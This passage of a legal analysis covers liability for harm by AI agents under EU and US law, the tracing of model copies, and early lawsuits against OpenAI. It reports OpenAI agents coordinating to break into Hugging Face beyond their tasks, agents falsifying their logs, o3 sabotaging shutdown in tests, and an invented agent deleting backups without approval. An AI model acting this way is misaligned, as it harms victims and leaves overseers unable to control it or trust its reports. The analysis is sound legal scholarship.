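Article 25 covers AI systems, but the Act has no equivalent rule for a firm that fine-tunes a general-purpose model, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The European Commission (2025) therefore issued guidelines that treat the fine-tuner as the provider of a new model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change when fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

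A common approximation is that training takes six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and every token (a short piece of text). A developer that trains a model with 500bn parameters on 10tn tokens uses:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 operations.

A third of the original training compute is 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning the model on 1bn tokens of database work would take 3 × 10^21 operations, a ten-thousandth of the original amount. The fine-tuner would have to use more than 3.3tn tokens to become a provider.

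Freshfields explains that if a fine-tuner doesn't know how much computing power the developer used and can't estimate it, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. In the example, a fine-tuner that used 2tn tokens would need 6 × 10^24 operations. That is below the true threshold of 10^25 but above the fixed one of about 3.3 × 10^24, so the fine-tuner would become a provider only because the developer had kept its figure secret.

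The European Commission deliberately set the threshold high. According to its *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning will fall below it, and a firm that exceeds it has duties only for its own modification. The threshold is fairly easy to check, but computing power is a poor measure of danger. Training on a few thousand examples in which nobody asks for permission might be enough to remove a model's habit of asking before it deletes anything. The fine-tuner in the invented case could have caused the whole loss this way while staying far below the threshold.

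Developers can also pass on their own duties. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a developer remains responsible for a model that others build into products for the EU unless the developer has explicitly excluded the EU market.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even if they were careful. Software counts as a product under the directive, whether the buyer installs it or uses it through the cloud, while American courts are still divided on whether software is a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

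The customer in the invented case could not use the directive, because only human beings can claim under it and it covers damaged data only if nobody used the data for professional purposes. A company that loses $40m of business records has to rely on contract law or on national rules about fault. The directive does not cover purely financial loss either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) discusses JPMorgan's decision to leave customers with any losses that its AI agent causes. It concludes that a firm selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money.

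Suppose instead that the operator works for a private clinic, and the agent deletes the record of a patient's drug allergy. A doctor prescribes the drug, and the patient suffers brain damage worth $10m in compensation. This patient can claim, and the directive sets out whom she can sue:

- She can sue the manufacturer of the product and the manufacturer of any defective component in it.
- If a manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, she can sue the company that stores and dispatches the product.
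- If she cannot identify any of these firms within the EU, she can ask a distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to answer within a month is itself liable.
- Some online marketplaces are liable on the same terms as distributors.

The developer would be a manufacturer, since its model is a component of the agent. Much as in American law, a supplier of a sound component is not liable. The supplier also has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the finished product.

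A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, also counts as a manufacturer. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment had not foreseen, and also creates or increases a hazard. This test does not depend on computing power, so the fine-tuner could easily meet it while remaining far below the Commission's one-third threshold. The fine-tuner would have a defence only if the defect lay in a part of the product it hadn't changed.

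The original developer may still be liable after someone else modifies its system. A modification counts as within the developer's control if it authorised or consented to the change, as a developer that sells fine-tuning as a service probably does. The developer is also responsible for defects that appear after release while it can still update the software, including those caused by its failure to supply a safety update.

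The operator might be liable too, because a firm that makes a product for its own use is a manufacturer. The host would probably be only a distributor. If it sold the model under its own name, it would count as a manufacturer and owe the patient full compensation. Otherwise it could avoid liability by naming the fine-tuner, provided the fine-tuner is established in the EU. The Californian court in *Loomis* made it harder than this for Amazon to avoid liability.

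### Proving a defect and collecting the money

The patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the firms to disclose relevant evidence, such as the developer's test results or the operator's logs. Judges must limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. If a firm refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes this if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

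Another presumption applies if the patient still faces excessive difficulty proving her case because it is technically complex. She then need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely, and the firms can try to prove otherwise. This is much more generous to victims than American negligence law.

In most EU countries a manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when the product was released. An AI developer may well argue this about unexpected behaviour. It would have to show that the best existing methods could not have found the problem, not just that its own testers missed it.

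Liability is joint and several, and contracts cannot reduce what the firms owe the patient. If the developer, the fine-tuner and the operator are all liable, she can claim the full $10m from any of them. But they have only $4.5m between them, so $5.5m will remain unpaid unless she can recover it from the host or the developer's parent company.

The parent is not liable merely because it owns the developer. However, the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who presents themselves as one by putting their name or trademark on the product. A parent that sells its subsidiary's model under the group's brand may therefore owe the whole sum as a manufacturer, and the patient would not need the evidence of involvement that *Vedanta* and *Bestfoods* require. A group could respond by giving the developer its own brand. Governments may set up compensation funds for victims of insolvent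 firms, but the directive does not require them to.

A firm that pays the patient can generally recover part of the money from the other firms, but not from a small software supplier if it waived that right in their contract. The limit for a small enterprise is 50 employees and €10m in turnover or assets, including those of linked companies. The developer in this example wouldn't qualify as small because its parent has $5bn, but a firm with a claim against the developer could still collect only the developer's $1m.

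Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. A company that builds such a model into a commercial product is solely liable for the model's defects, since the patient can't sue the volunteers who made it. The exemption is less certain for a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services.

### Which countries are ready

EU countries must put this directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The new rules originally covered products placed on the market after that date, and the old rules covered those placed before it, so neither covered products released on the day itself. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this in May by changing the date in the new rules to 8 December.

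Many EU countries will miss the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) surveyed all 27 less than four months beforehand and found that only three had finished. The table updates that survey using Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) for Germany, Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) for Sweden and Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) for Austria.

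| Countries | Latest known position |
|---|---|
| Hungary, Lithuania, Croatia | Adopted laws in December 2025, June 2026 and July 2026 |
| Germany | Passed its law in October 2026, to apply from 9 December |
| Sweden | Committee backed the bill on 19 November; proposed start is 1 January 2027 |
| Austria | No government bill before parliament on 4 December |
| Netherlands, Slovakia | Bills before parliament in August, with adoption expected in the autumn |
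| Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Poland, Slovenia | Had draft laws by August |
| Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania | Had taken first steps by August but published no draft |
| Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain | No known public progress by August |

Delay matters to victims because a directive binds governments, and nobody can sue a private company directly under one. A patient in a country that missed the deadline would have to rely on the old law or sue her government for failing to act in time. Judges must interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as the old law's wording allows.

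National laws will also differ a little. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to deny manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, which makes it a better place to sue over unexpected AI behaviour. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that might make it easier for claimants to use the presumption for complex cases. Courts may have to decide whether this wording is allowed, because countries generally may not make their laws stricter or more lenient than the directive.

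### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022, for claims based on fault. It would have covered any harm that national law compensates, including harm to companies, so it could have helped the customer who lost $40m of records.

The proposal would have changed two rules of evidence. It would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and let them presume that a firm's fault led to an AI system's harmful output. To get the presumption, the customer would have had to prove that the firm broke a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage, that the breach had probably influenced what the agent did, and that the agent's action caused the loss. For systems that are not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought causation was excessively difficult to prove.

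The customer would have had no right to disclosure under the proposal, because the record-keeping agent is not high-risk, but might have benefited from the presumption. If the customer had proved that the operator should have required human approval for deletions, the operator would have had to show that the records would have been lost anyway. The proposal did not make a parent company liable for its subsidiary or divide the loss between firms.

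The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 to help simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. That may be true of prevention, but the AI Act does not provide compensation.

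Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens wants a new law to also cover the development and testing of AI. The Product Liability Directive leaves a gap there, since a firm is not liable for a product it has neither placed on the market nor put into service. Stanciuc mentions the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. Even if OpenAI had been selling those agents, the directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because companies cannot claim compensation under it.

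### California's rule against blaming the AI

American legislators have mostly left compensation to the common law. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, changes it slightly by barring a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

In the invented case, the operator could not avoid liability by claiming that the agent chose to delete the backups without instructions. The statute also covers the developer and the fine-tuner. The host might argue that it only ran someone else's model and so did not develop, modify or use it, but that argument seems weak for a business that earns money from the model every day.

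Each firm keeps all its other defences, so it can still argue that its conduct did not cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen the loss, or that another firm was more at fault. A developer barred from arguing that the agent acted on its own can instead argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, which might persuade the same jury. The rule stops lawyers from inviting jurors to blame the software, but jurors can still shift that blame to the victim, as some participants did in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues.

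### Safety laws that count a group's revenue

California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Its strictest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500m. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is under its control or shares a controlling owner with it. These large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All developers covered by the law must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

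A group therefore can't avoid the strictest duties by training its models in a subsidiary with little revenue. In Pargendler's terms, the statute removes only the regulatory partition. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties for breaking the safety rules, up to $1m per violation. The developer in the invented case has $1m in total, so a single penalty could take everything a victim might have collected.

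The law also does little about the rest of the chain. It covers a fine-tuner only if the fine-tuner itself used enough computing power to reach the threshold, and it places no duties on operators. The customer's loss would not count as a catastrophe either, because property damage must exceed $1bn to qualify.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to SB 53, with the same $500m revenue test that counts affiliates. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties rise to $3m for repeated violations, but victims can't sue under this law either.

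### Colorado and the AI LEAD Act

In 2024, Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad law on the AI supply chain, but its legislators replaced it in 2026 before it took effect. The original would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems. The replacement, which applies from January 2027, focuses on disclosure. It covers automated systems used in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans. Developers must tell deployers about their systems' intended uses and limitations, and deployers must tell people when they use such a system and explain decisions that go against them.

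The provision most relevant to liability restricts the use of contracts to shift the cost of discrimination, which protects a small employer that signs a large vendor's standard terms. The law would not apply to the customer's lost records.

The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would go much further. It would define AI systems as products and let victims sue developers for defective design, missing warnings, broken promises about the product, or selling a system in an unreasonably dangerous condition. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially changed the system or intentionally misused it. The bill would also restrict contract terms that limit a developer's liability and require foreign developers to appoint a US agent to receive lawsuits. It contains no general rule that a parent company must pay its subsidiary's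 debts. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The table sets these laws against the three ways in which responsibility can be divided.

| Law | Companies in one group | Independent firms | Copies of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Parent's turnover may raise fines; no effect on damages | Gives each role its own duties | Requires logs, but only for high-risk systems |
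| Product Liability Directive | Reaches a parent that puts its name on the product | Joint and several liability, for harm to individuals | Victim need not identify the copy if all share the defect |
| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | No effect | Easier proof of causation; no rule on shares | Access to evidence about high-risk systems |
| AB 316 | No effect | Removes one defence; firms can still blame each other | Victim must still find out whose copy it was |
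| SB 53 and RAISE | Affiliates' revenue decides who must comply; no effect on damages | Duties fall almost entirely on developers | No effect |
| Colorado's law | No effect | Information passes to deployers; limits on shifting costs | No effect |
| AI LEAD Act (proposed) | No general rule | Developers liable for defects; deployers for major changes or misuse | Same as the Product Liability Directive |

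### Federal pre-emption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or pre-empts, conflicting state laws. Congress had considered pre-empting state AI laws but had passed no general statute doing so by early December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and told other agencies to look for ways to withhold some federal funding from states whose laws they considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so AB 316 and SB 53 remain enforceable unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

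The wording of any future federal law would matter greatly to victims. If a ban on state laws that regulate AI exempted laws that apply to every industry, as it might, negligence and ordinary product liability would survive, and the customer could still sue the developer and the host. AB 316 would be at greater risk because it applies only to AI, and without it defendants could again try to blame the agent. If Congress also removed SB 53 and RAISE without replacing them, a group could again avoid having to publish a safety plan by putting its developer in a small subsidiary.

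## Can a harmful act be traced when many copies of a model were involved?

California's AB 316 stops a company from arguing that its AI system acted on its own, but a victim can use that rule only after finding out whose system caused the harm. Investigators can often identify a human wrongdoer from camera footage or a fingerprint, but an instance of an AI model has no body, and thousands of other instances may be running the same model.

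### Why copies are hard to tell apart

In Arbel and colleagues' home-network story, the logs show that an agent approved the illegal routing under the name "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)". If the name is genuine, it identifies a model and a version, but not the person whose instructions the agent was following. Every copy of that version has the same weights, so examining the model cannot distinguish the homeowner's copy from a stranger's. The copies differ only in their instructions, memory and permissions, which are lost when a copy shuts down unless somebody has saved them.

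The homeowner's single tap on a phone also activated several companies' systems, including models from Anthropic, OpenAI and a Chinese developer, as well as Amazon's Alexa and a crowd-sourced mapping service. Srinivasan, in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, explains why existing law is hard to apply here. The rule on component parts assumes that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance, but a coordinating agent may choose specialist agents from other companies while it works. No human then picks the combination, and an operator may not know which agents worked on its behalf.

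An agent that runs for months may receive new weights, instructions and memories, so the version that a court's expert tests may not behave like the one that did the damage. The expert also can't read an agent's goals directly from its weights and must infer them largely from its behaviour.

Some people will try to make tracing harder. Arbel and colleagues suggest that the culprit in their story might be a stranger who bypassed the safeguards on one company's model and used it to launch fifteen copies of another, which laid a trap for the homeowner's agent. The logs would point to the homeowner. Even a well-meaning operator has a reason to prefer agents that are hard to trace, because it might have to pay for harm they cause.

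### One operator or several

If one company ran all the copies, the victim usually doesn't need to know which of them acted. The law already takes this approach to employees, so a patient who finds that hospital staff left a swab inside her can sue the hospital without naming the nurse. AI agents are not employees, so a claim over their acts would normally rest on the company's own carelessness, such as letting all its agents delete files without approval. That carelessness is the same whichever copy deleted the files. A claim that the model itself was defective is similar, because copies with the same weights share the same flaw.

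Which copy caused the harm can still matter if the company was careless about only some of them. Suppose the operator in the invented case ran forty copies of a tested agent and ten of an untested update. If using the update was the operator's only mistake, the customer has to show that one of those ten copies deleted the records.

The problem is much harder when several companies ran the copies. Suppose the customer had hired three firms, whose agents all used the same model and worked in the same database through one shared login. One agent deleted the records and the backups, but the database recorded only the login. The customer must normally prove that a particular firm's agent probably did it. If one firm ran sixty of the hundred copies, it seems more likely than not that one of its agents was responsible, but courts are reluctant to decide a case on such odds alone. In *Smith v. Rapid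 Transit* (1945), an unidentified bus forced a woman's car off the road at night. She sued the only company licensed to run a bus line on that street, but the highest court in Massachusetts held that this was not enough because the bus might have been a private one.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a swarm of short-lived computing environments carrying out many thousands of actions. The company had reconstructed the timeline from a log of more than 17,000 events, but it did not know which model the attacker had used, or whether the model was running on a commercial host or on the attacker's own computers. It also lacked a thin identity, meaning a link from the agents to a responsible human or company.

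OpenAI, which ran the agents, linked them to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, and on 17 July it got in touch to ask whether the break-in had affected its own data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Two days later one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert. On 20 July the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it announced this the next day. If OpenAI had kept poorer records or stayed silent, Hugging Face might have had nobody to sue. Tracing the traffic might have misled Hugging Face, because the agents had used another business's computing environment as a staging ground.

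OpenAI then let outside investigators examine its records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were instances of an internal research model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had built both models and launched all the agents, so Hugging Face wouldn't need to show which of the 700 took a particular file. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face".

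Separating the agents' contributions would have been extremely difficult. Forlini recounts that one agent found credentials for Hugging Face and designed a malicious upload, which hundreds of others were using within hours. Another, with PHASEONE in its name, handed out tasks that other agents divided and passed on. METR's investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. They spent six days there and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. They had so much material to analyse that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. Few victims could afford such an investigation, and even fewer would get access to the records.

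Suppose that fifty companies had each launched fourteen of the 700 agents. Hugging Face would have had to find out which companies' agents took part and what each had contributed. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, and any one company could reply that the other 686 agents would have broken in anyway. American courts can prevent every company from escaping liability this way by asking whether each defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. They have done this when two fires merged and burned down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. The company whose agent designed the upload would probably meet that test, but a company whose agents only copied a few files on the last day might not.

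### Whether the law must identify the agent itself

OpenAI's announcement supplied a "thin" identity for the attackers. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law will also need "thick" identity, a way to pick out one lasting AI agent with coherent goals from among many copies and models. They argue that making humans pay will often fail to prevent harm, because the human may be abroad, dead or unable to pay, and even a careful and solvent one cannot check every decision an agent makes.

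They compare this to a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. If the law could punish only Walmart, it couldn't deter the person who could most easily have prevented the killings. AI agents already change their plans when a tool is slow or costly, so they expect agents to respond to legal penalties that obstruct their goals. But the law has to punish the right agent. They imagine twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna is always blamed for what Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either succeeds, the law has to punish both.

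It is unclear which kind of twins AI copies resemble. *The Pando Problem* points out that "one AI" could mean a single conversation, all the instances of a model, or a family of models that keeps its name and character through updates. It compares AIs to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from one root system. Cutting down one trunk leaves the rest standing, and shutting down one instance may achieve just as little. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit no single description. Each had its own test to pass, but METR found that some risked failing theirs by running experiments to gather information for the group.

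Arbel and colleagues also cite tests by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted it more when told that the computer held their only copy. This suggests some models treat the survival of another copy as a partial substitute for their own. However, the effect was fairly small, and the experiment did not test how models respond to legal penalties.

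Other scholars think the law can do without thick identity. Jack Balkin, a Yale law professor, wrote in 2015 that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when AI causes injury. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose judging AI by objective standards because AI programs lack intentions in the human sense. In copyright cases, they would ask whether a company had done enough to reduce the risk of infringement, rather than litigate each output. A court using this approach would rarely need to know which copy produced which output. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, similarly argue that the law can attribute an AI's conduct to people and companies without making the AI a legal person. The law firm Jones Walker lists developers, deployers, integrators and users among those who might be responsible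 under this view.

Shruti Rajagopalan of George Mason University's Mercatus Center argues against penalising AI because "only humans respond to the incentives the law creates" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents*, 2026). In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), she observes that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all been legal persons, but always through human officeholders whom the law could find, question and replace. AI agents sometimes have no such human. Her objection therefore makes thin identity more important.

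For compensation, Balkin's side has the better argument at present. AI agents own nothing, so a victim who identifies the exact agent that did the damage still can't collect from it. The Walmart comparison also understates what holding humans liable can do, since a developer can retrain a model in a way that an employer can't retrain a murderer. Thick identity would become useful if the law gave agents something to lose, which Arbel and colleagues want to do through A-corps, companies that humans own and AIs run.

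### When any of several firms could be responsible

Courts have sometimes helped victims who could not show which of several defendants had injured them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third at the same time, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court required each shooter to prove that he had not fired the pellet, and held both liable for the whole injury because neither could. It reasoned that both had done wrong and that defendants are usually better placed than the victim to show what happened. Lawyers call this rule alternative liability.

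The rule would help the customer whose three contractors shared a login. If all three had let their agents delete files without approval, each would have to prove that its own agents were not to blame, and the firms hold whatever logs exist. If none could prove this, the customer could collect the full $40m from any of them. The rule would not apply if one of the three had taken every reasonable precaution but its agent might still have deleted the records, because the customer could not show that a careless firm was responsible. Nor would the rule have helped Hugging Face on 16 July, when the attacker might have been almost anyone.

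The same court considered a much larger group of possible culprits in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell developed tumours because her mother had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made it, and after so many years she couldn't show which had made her mother's pills. The court thought it unfair to apply *Summers* to a handful of defendants when the culprit might not be among them. It held that if Sindell sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market, each would owe a share of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it hadn't made the pills. California's courts later confirmed that this liability is several, not joint and several.

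Market share was a reasonable measure because all the companies sold essentially the same drug, and each pill carried about the same risk. Copies of an AI model have the same weights, but an agent that can only read files is far less dangerous than one that can delete them. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court refused to apply market-share liability to handguns, partly because the manufacturers' sales practices created different degrees of risk. The risks created by different operators of an AI model probably vary at least as much.

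Hosts are a better candidate. Suppose three hosts offer the same open-weight model without checking who uses it. A fraudster uses one of them to steal $10m, and no surviving record shows which one. The hosts handle 50%, 30% and 10% of the model's traffic, and the other 10% comes from private computers. If a court found all three careless and applied *Sindell*, they would owe $5m, $3m and $1m, and the victim would bear the remaining $1m. This assumes that traffic is a fair measure of risk, which would be wrong if fraudsters preferred the smallest host.

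Under another doctrine, concert of action, everyone who joins a wrongful plan or knowingly gives it substantial help is liable for the result. In *Bierczynski v. Rogers* (1968), two young men raced their cars on a public road and one hit another vehicle. The Delaware Supreme Court held both drivers liable. Companies that agreed to send agents into a rival's network would likewise all be liable, and the rival wouldn't need to identify whose agent got in.

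The doctrine is much less helpful when only the agents cooperate. If fifty companies had owned the agents on the message board, the agents' messages would show that the programs coordinated, but not that the companies had agreed to anything. A company that read the messages and left its agents running would be more exposed to liability, because it would be knowingly helping. Hosts have a fairly strong defence. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by offering the attackers' organisation the same service as everyone else.

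### What a company knows through its copies

Some claims depend on what a company knew. An American court may combine what different employees knew, even if no single employee knew all of it. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash at a time by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals as the law required. The appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew.

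This could matter to the customer in the invented case if the host used AI agents to answer complaints. One instance might have read that the operator's agents were deleting backups, while another renewed the operator's account. If courts pooled what the instances had received, the host would count as knowing that it was supplying a dangerous operator. But the doctrine developed for human employees, and a court might decide that a message no person has read is not knowledge. The customer could avoid the question by arguing that the host had reason to know, since a careful company would have had someone read such complaints. Ayres and Balkin favour this kind of objective standard.

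The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and METR found that agents joined it despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI found the evidence on 20 July. If the agents' recorded reasoning counted as the company's knowledge, OpenAI would have known about the attack nine days earlier.

Courts limit the pooling of knowledge even among human employees. In *United States v. Science Applications* (2010), another federal appeals court refused to find that a company had guilty knowledge by combining what individually innocent employees knew. The doctrine also applies only within a single company, so a court would not treat the host as knowing what the fine-tuner's agents had learned.

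### IDs, signed permissions and logs

With better records, victims could often do without these doctrines. An agent ID works somewhat like a number plate: the agent presents it to the websites and other agents it deals with, and a register or certificate connects the ID to an operator. Arbel and colleagues compare this to the rules that make banks verify their customers. They cite Alan Chan and colleagues' 2024 proposal for such IDs as a possible solution to the problem of thin identity, but not thick identity. Srinivasan reports that NIST, the American standards agency, made agent identity a priority in an initiative it announced in February 2026.

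A signed delegation token is similar to a letter of authority. The operator writes a short digital statement, for instance that an agent may edit one customer's files until Friday but may not delete any, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the text. If the agent passes part of the job to another agent, it can attach a second signed statement with narrower permissions, which creates a chain leading back to the operator. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) describes the authority that such a system would need to record. The user can revoke this authority, it never exceeds the user's own permissions, and the agent acts as the user's representative, not as a new account holder.

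Logs record what agents did. Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log entry each time one agent hands work to another, recording which agent acted, which developer built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Without such entries, she argues, a court has no basis for dividing fault among the companies.

| Record | What it could help prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
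| Agent ID | Whose credentials the agent presented | Whether someone had stolen them, and what the agent did |
| Signed delegation token | What the operator had authorised, and for how long | Whether the agent kept to the limits, and whether the model was defective |
| Log of each hand-over | Which instructions and results passed between agents, and in what order | Whether the log is complete and genuine, and who launched an agent without an ID |

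In the invented case, a token that let the agent delete backups would be strong evidence against the operator. If the token prohibited deletion and the database carried out the command anyway, suspicion would shift to whoever was supposed to enforce the limit. The log might then show that the operator's agent had passed on the prohibition correctly and that a specialist agent from another company had not followed it. For the three firms with the shared login, separate IDs alone would probably have been enough to identify whose agent it was.

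Agents can also tamper with the records. METR estimated that over 7% of the transcripts it examined contained falsified entries, in which an agent made it look as though it had run a different command. The falsifications it found were small tests and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out that agents had successfully altered other records. Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity. A log is therefore much better evidence if it comes from a separate system that the agents can't access.

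Companies control most of these logs and have reasons not to keep them. An American federal judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to a company only if the company should have preserved them for a lawsuit and destroyed them to keep them from the other side. A company that routinely deletes its logs after a week, before anyone has complained, usually avoids that presumption. The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs would have covered the three months before the FBI's visit in the home-network story, but it applies only to high-risk systems. Srinivasan thinks that much of the technology for logging and identification already exists, but that a legal duty to use it is missing.

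### Models that anyone can run

None of these records is guaranteed when the model is open-weight. An operator that downloads the weights and runs them on its own computers can leave out the ID, sign nothing and keep no logs, and no host has an account in its name. If the operator rents computers or uses a commercial host, the billing records may still identify it, and a victim may be able to obtain them by suing an unnamed defendant and asking the court to order disclosure.

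Websites could refuse agents that have no ID. In Zhang and Xu's scheme, a platform must admit agents that meet a certified standard but may exclude all others. That would give operators of open-weight models a reason to identify themselves if their agents need to make purchases or use customers' accounts. It would not stop an agent that breaks in or uses somebody else's password, as the agents did at Hugging Face.

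When the operator of an open-weight model is untraceable, the victim may have only the developer left to sue.

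## What are the first lawsuits against AI companies testing?

Suing an AI developer can mean choosing among several companies. OpenAI is a nonprofit foundation that controls a group of for-profit companies, and plaintiffs have named from two to seven of them. In two other cases, the plaintiffs sued a firm that shared no owner with the company they had dealt with.

### OpenAI's companies

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit business in 2019. In October 2025, a restructuring turned that business into OpenAI Group PBC ("Group" below), a public benefit corporation, which can earn profits for shareholders but must also pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls Group, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*.

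The Foundation does this with a minority of the shares. It received 26% in the restructuring, with a right to more if Group's value reaches a set level, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains. Microsoft held about 27%, worth around $135bn, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. At the same share price, the Foundation's stake was worth about $130bn.

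Three more companies matter in the lawsuits. OpenAI OpCo develops ChatGPT commercially and manages its subscriptions, OpenAI Global is OpCo's direct parent, and OpenAI Holdings owns the intellectual property. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) gives this account, but other plaintiffs describe the corporate structure differently.

Nearly the same people run the Foundation and Group. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring a year later, reports that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on Group's board. Under *Bestfoods*, courts presume that shared directors act for the subsidiary, so a plaintiff who wants to hold the Foundation liable needs evidence of something the Foundation itself did.

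State officials may have helped to create such evidence. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions before letting the restructuring go ahead. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). One condition left a Foundation committee with the power to halt a model's release. That power alone would probably not make the Foundation liable, but minutes showing how the committee used it might.

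### Two defendants or seven

The California Attorney General sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. Florida had sued in June over harms it attributes to ChatGPT, including suicides and mass shootings. Michael Lines alleges in Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*, filed in July, that OpenAI's GPT-4o model reinforced his delusions before he attempted suicide in March 2025. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges in Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed in April, that ChatGPT encouraged a former boyfriend who was stalking her. The table also includes Ted Entertainment's federal *Class Action Complaint*.

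| Defendant | California | Florida | Lines | Doe | Ted Entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under its old name |
| Group | Yes | Yes | Yes, as the renamed OpCo | Yes, as successor | Yes |
| OpCo | No | Yes | Not separately | Yes | Yes |
| Holdings | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Global | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
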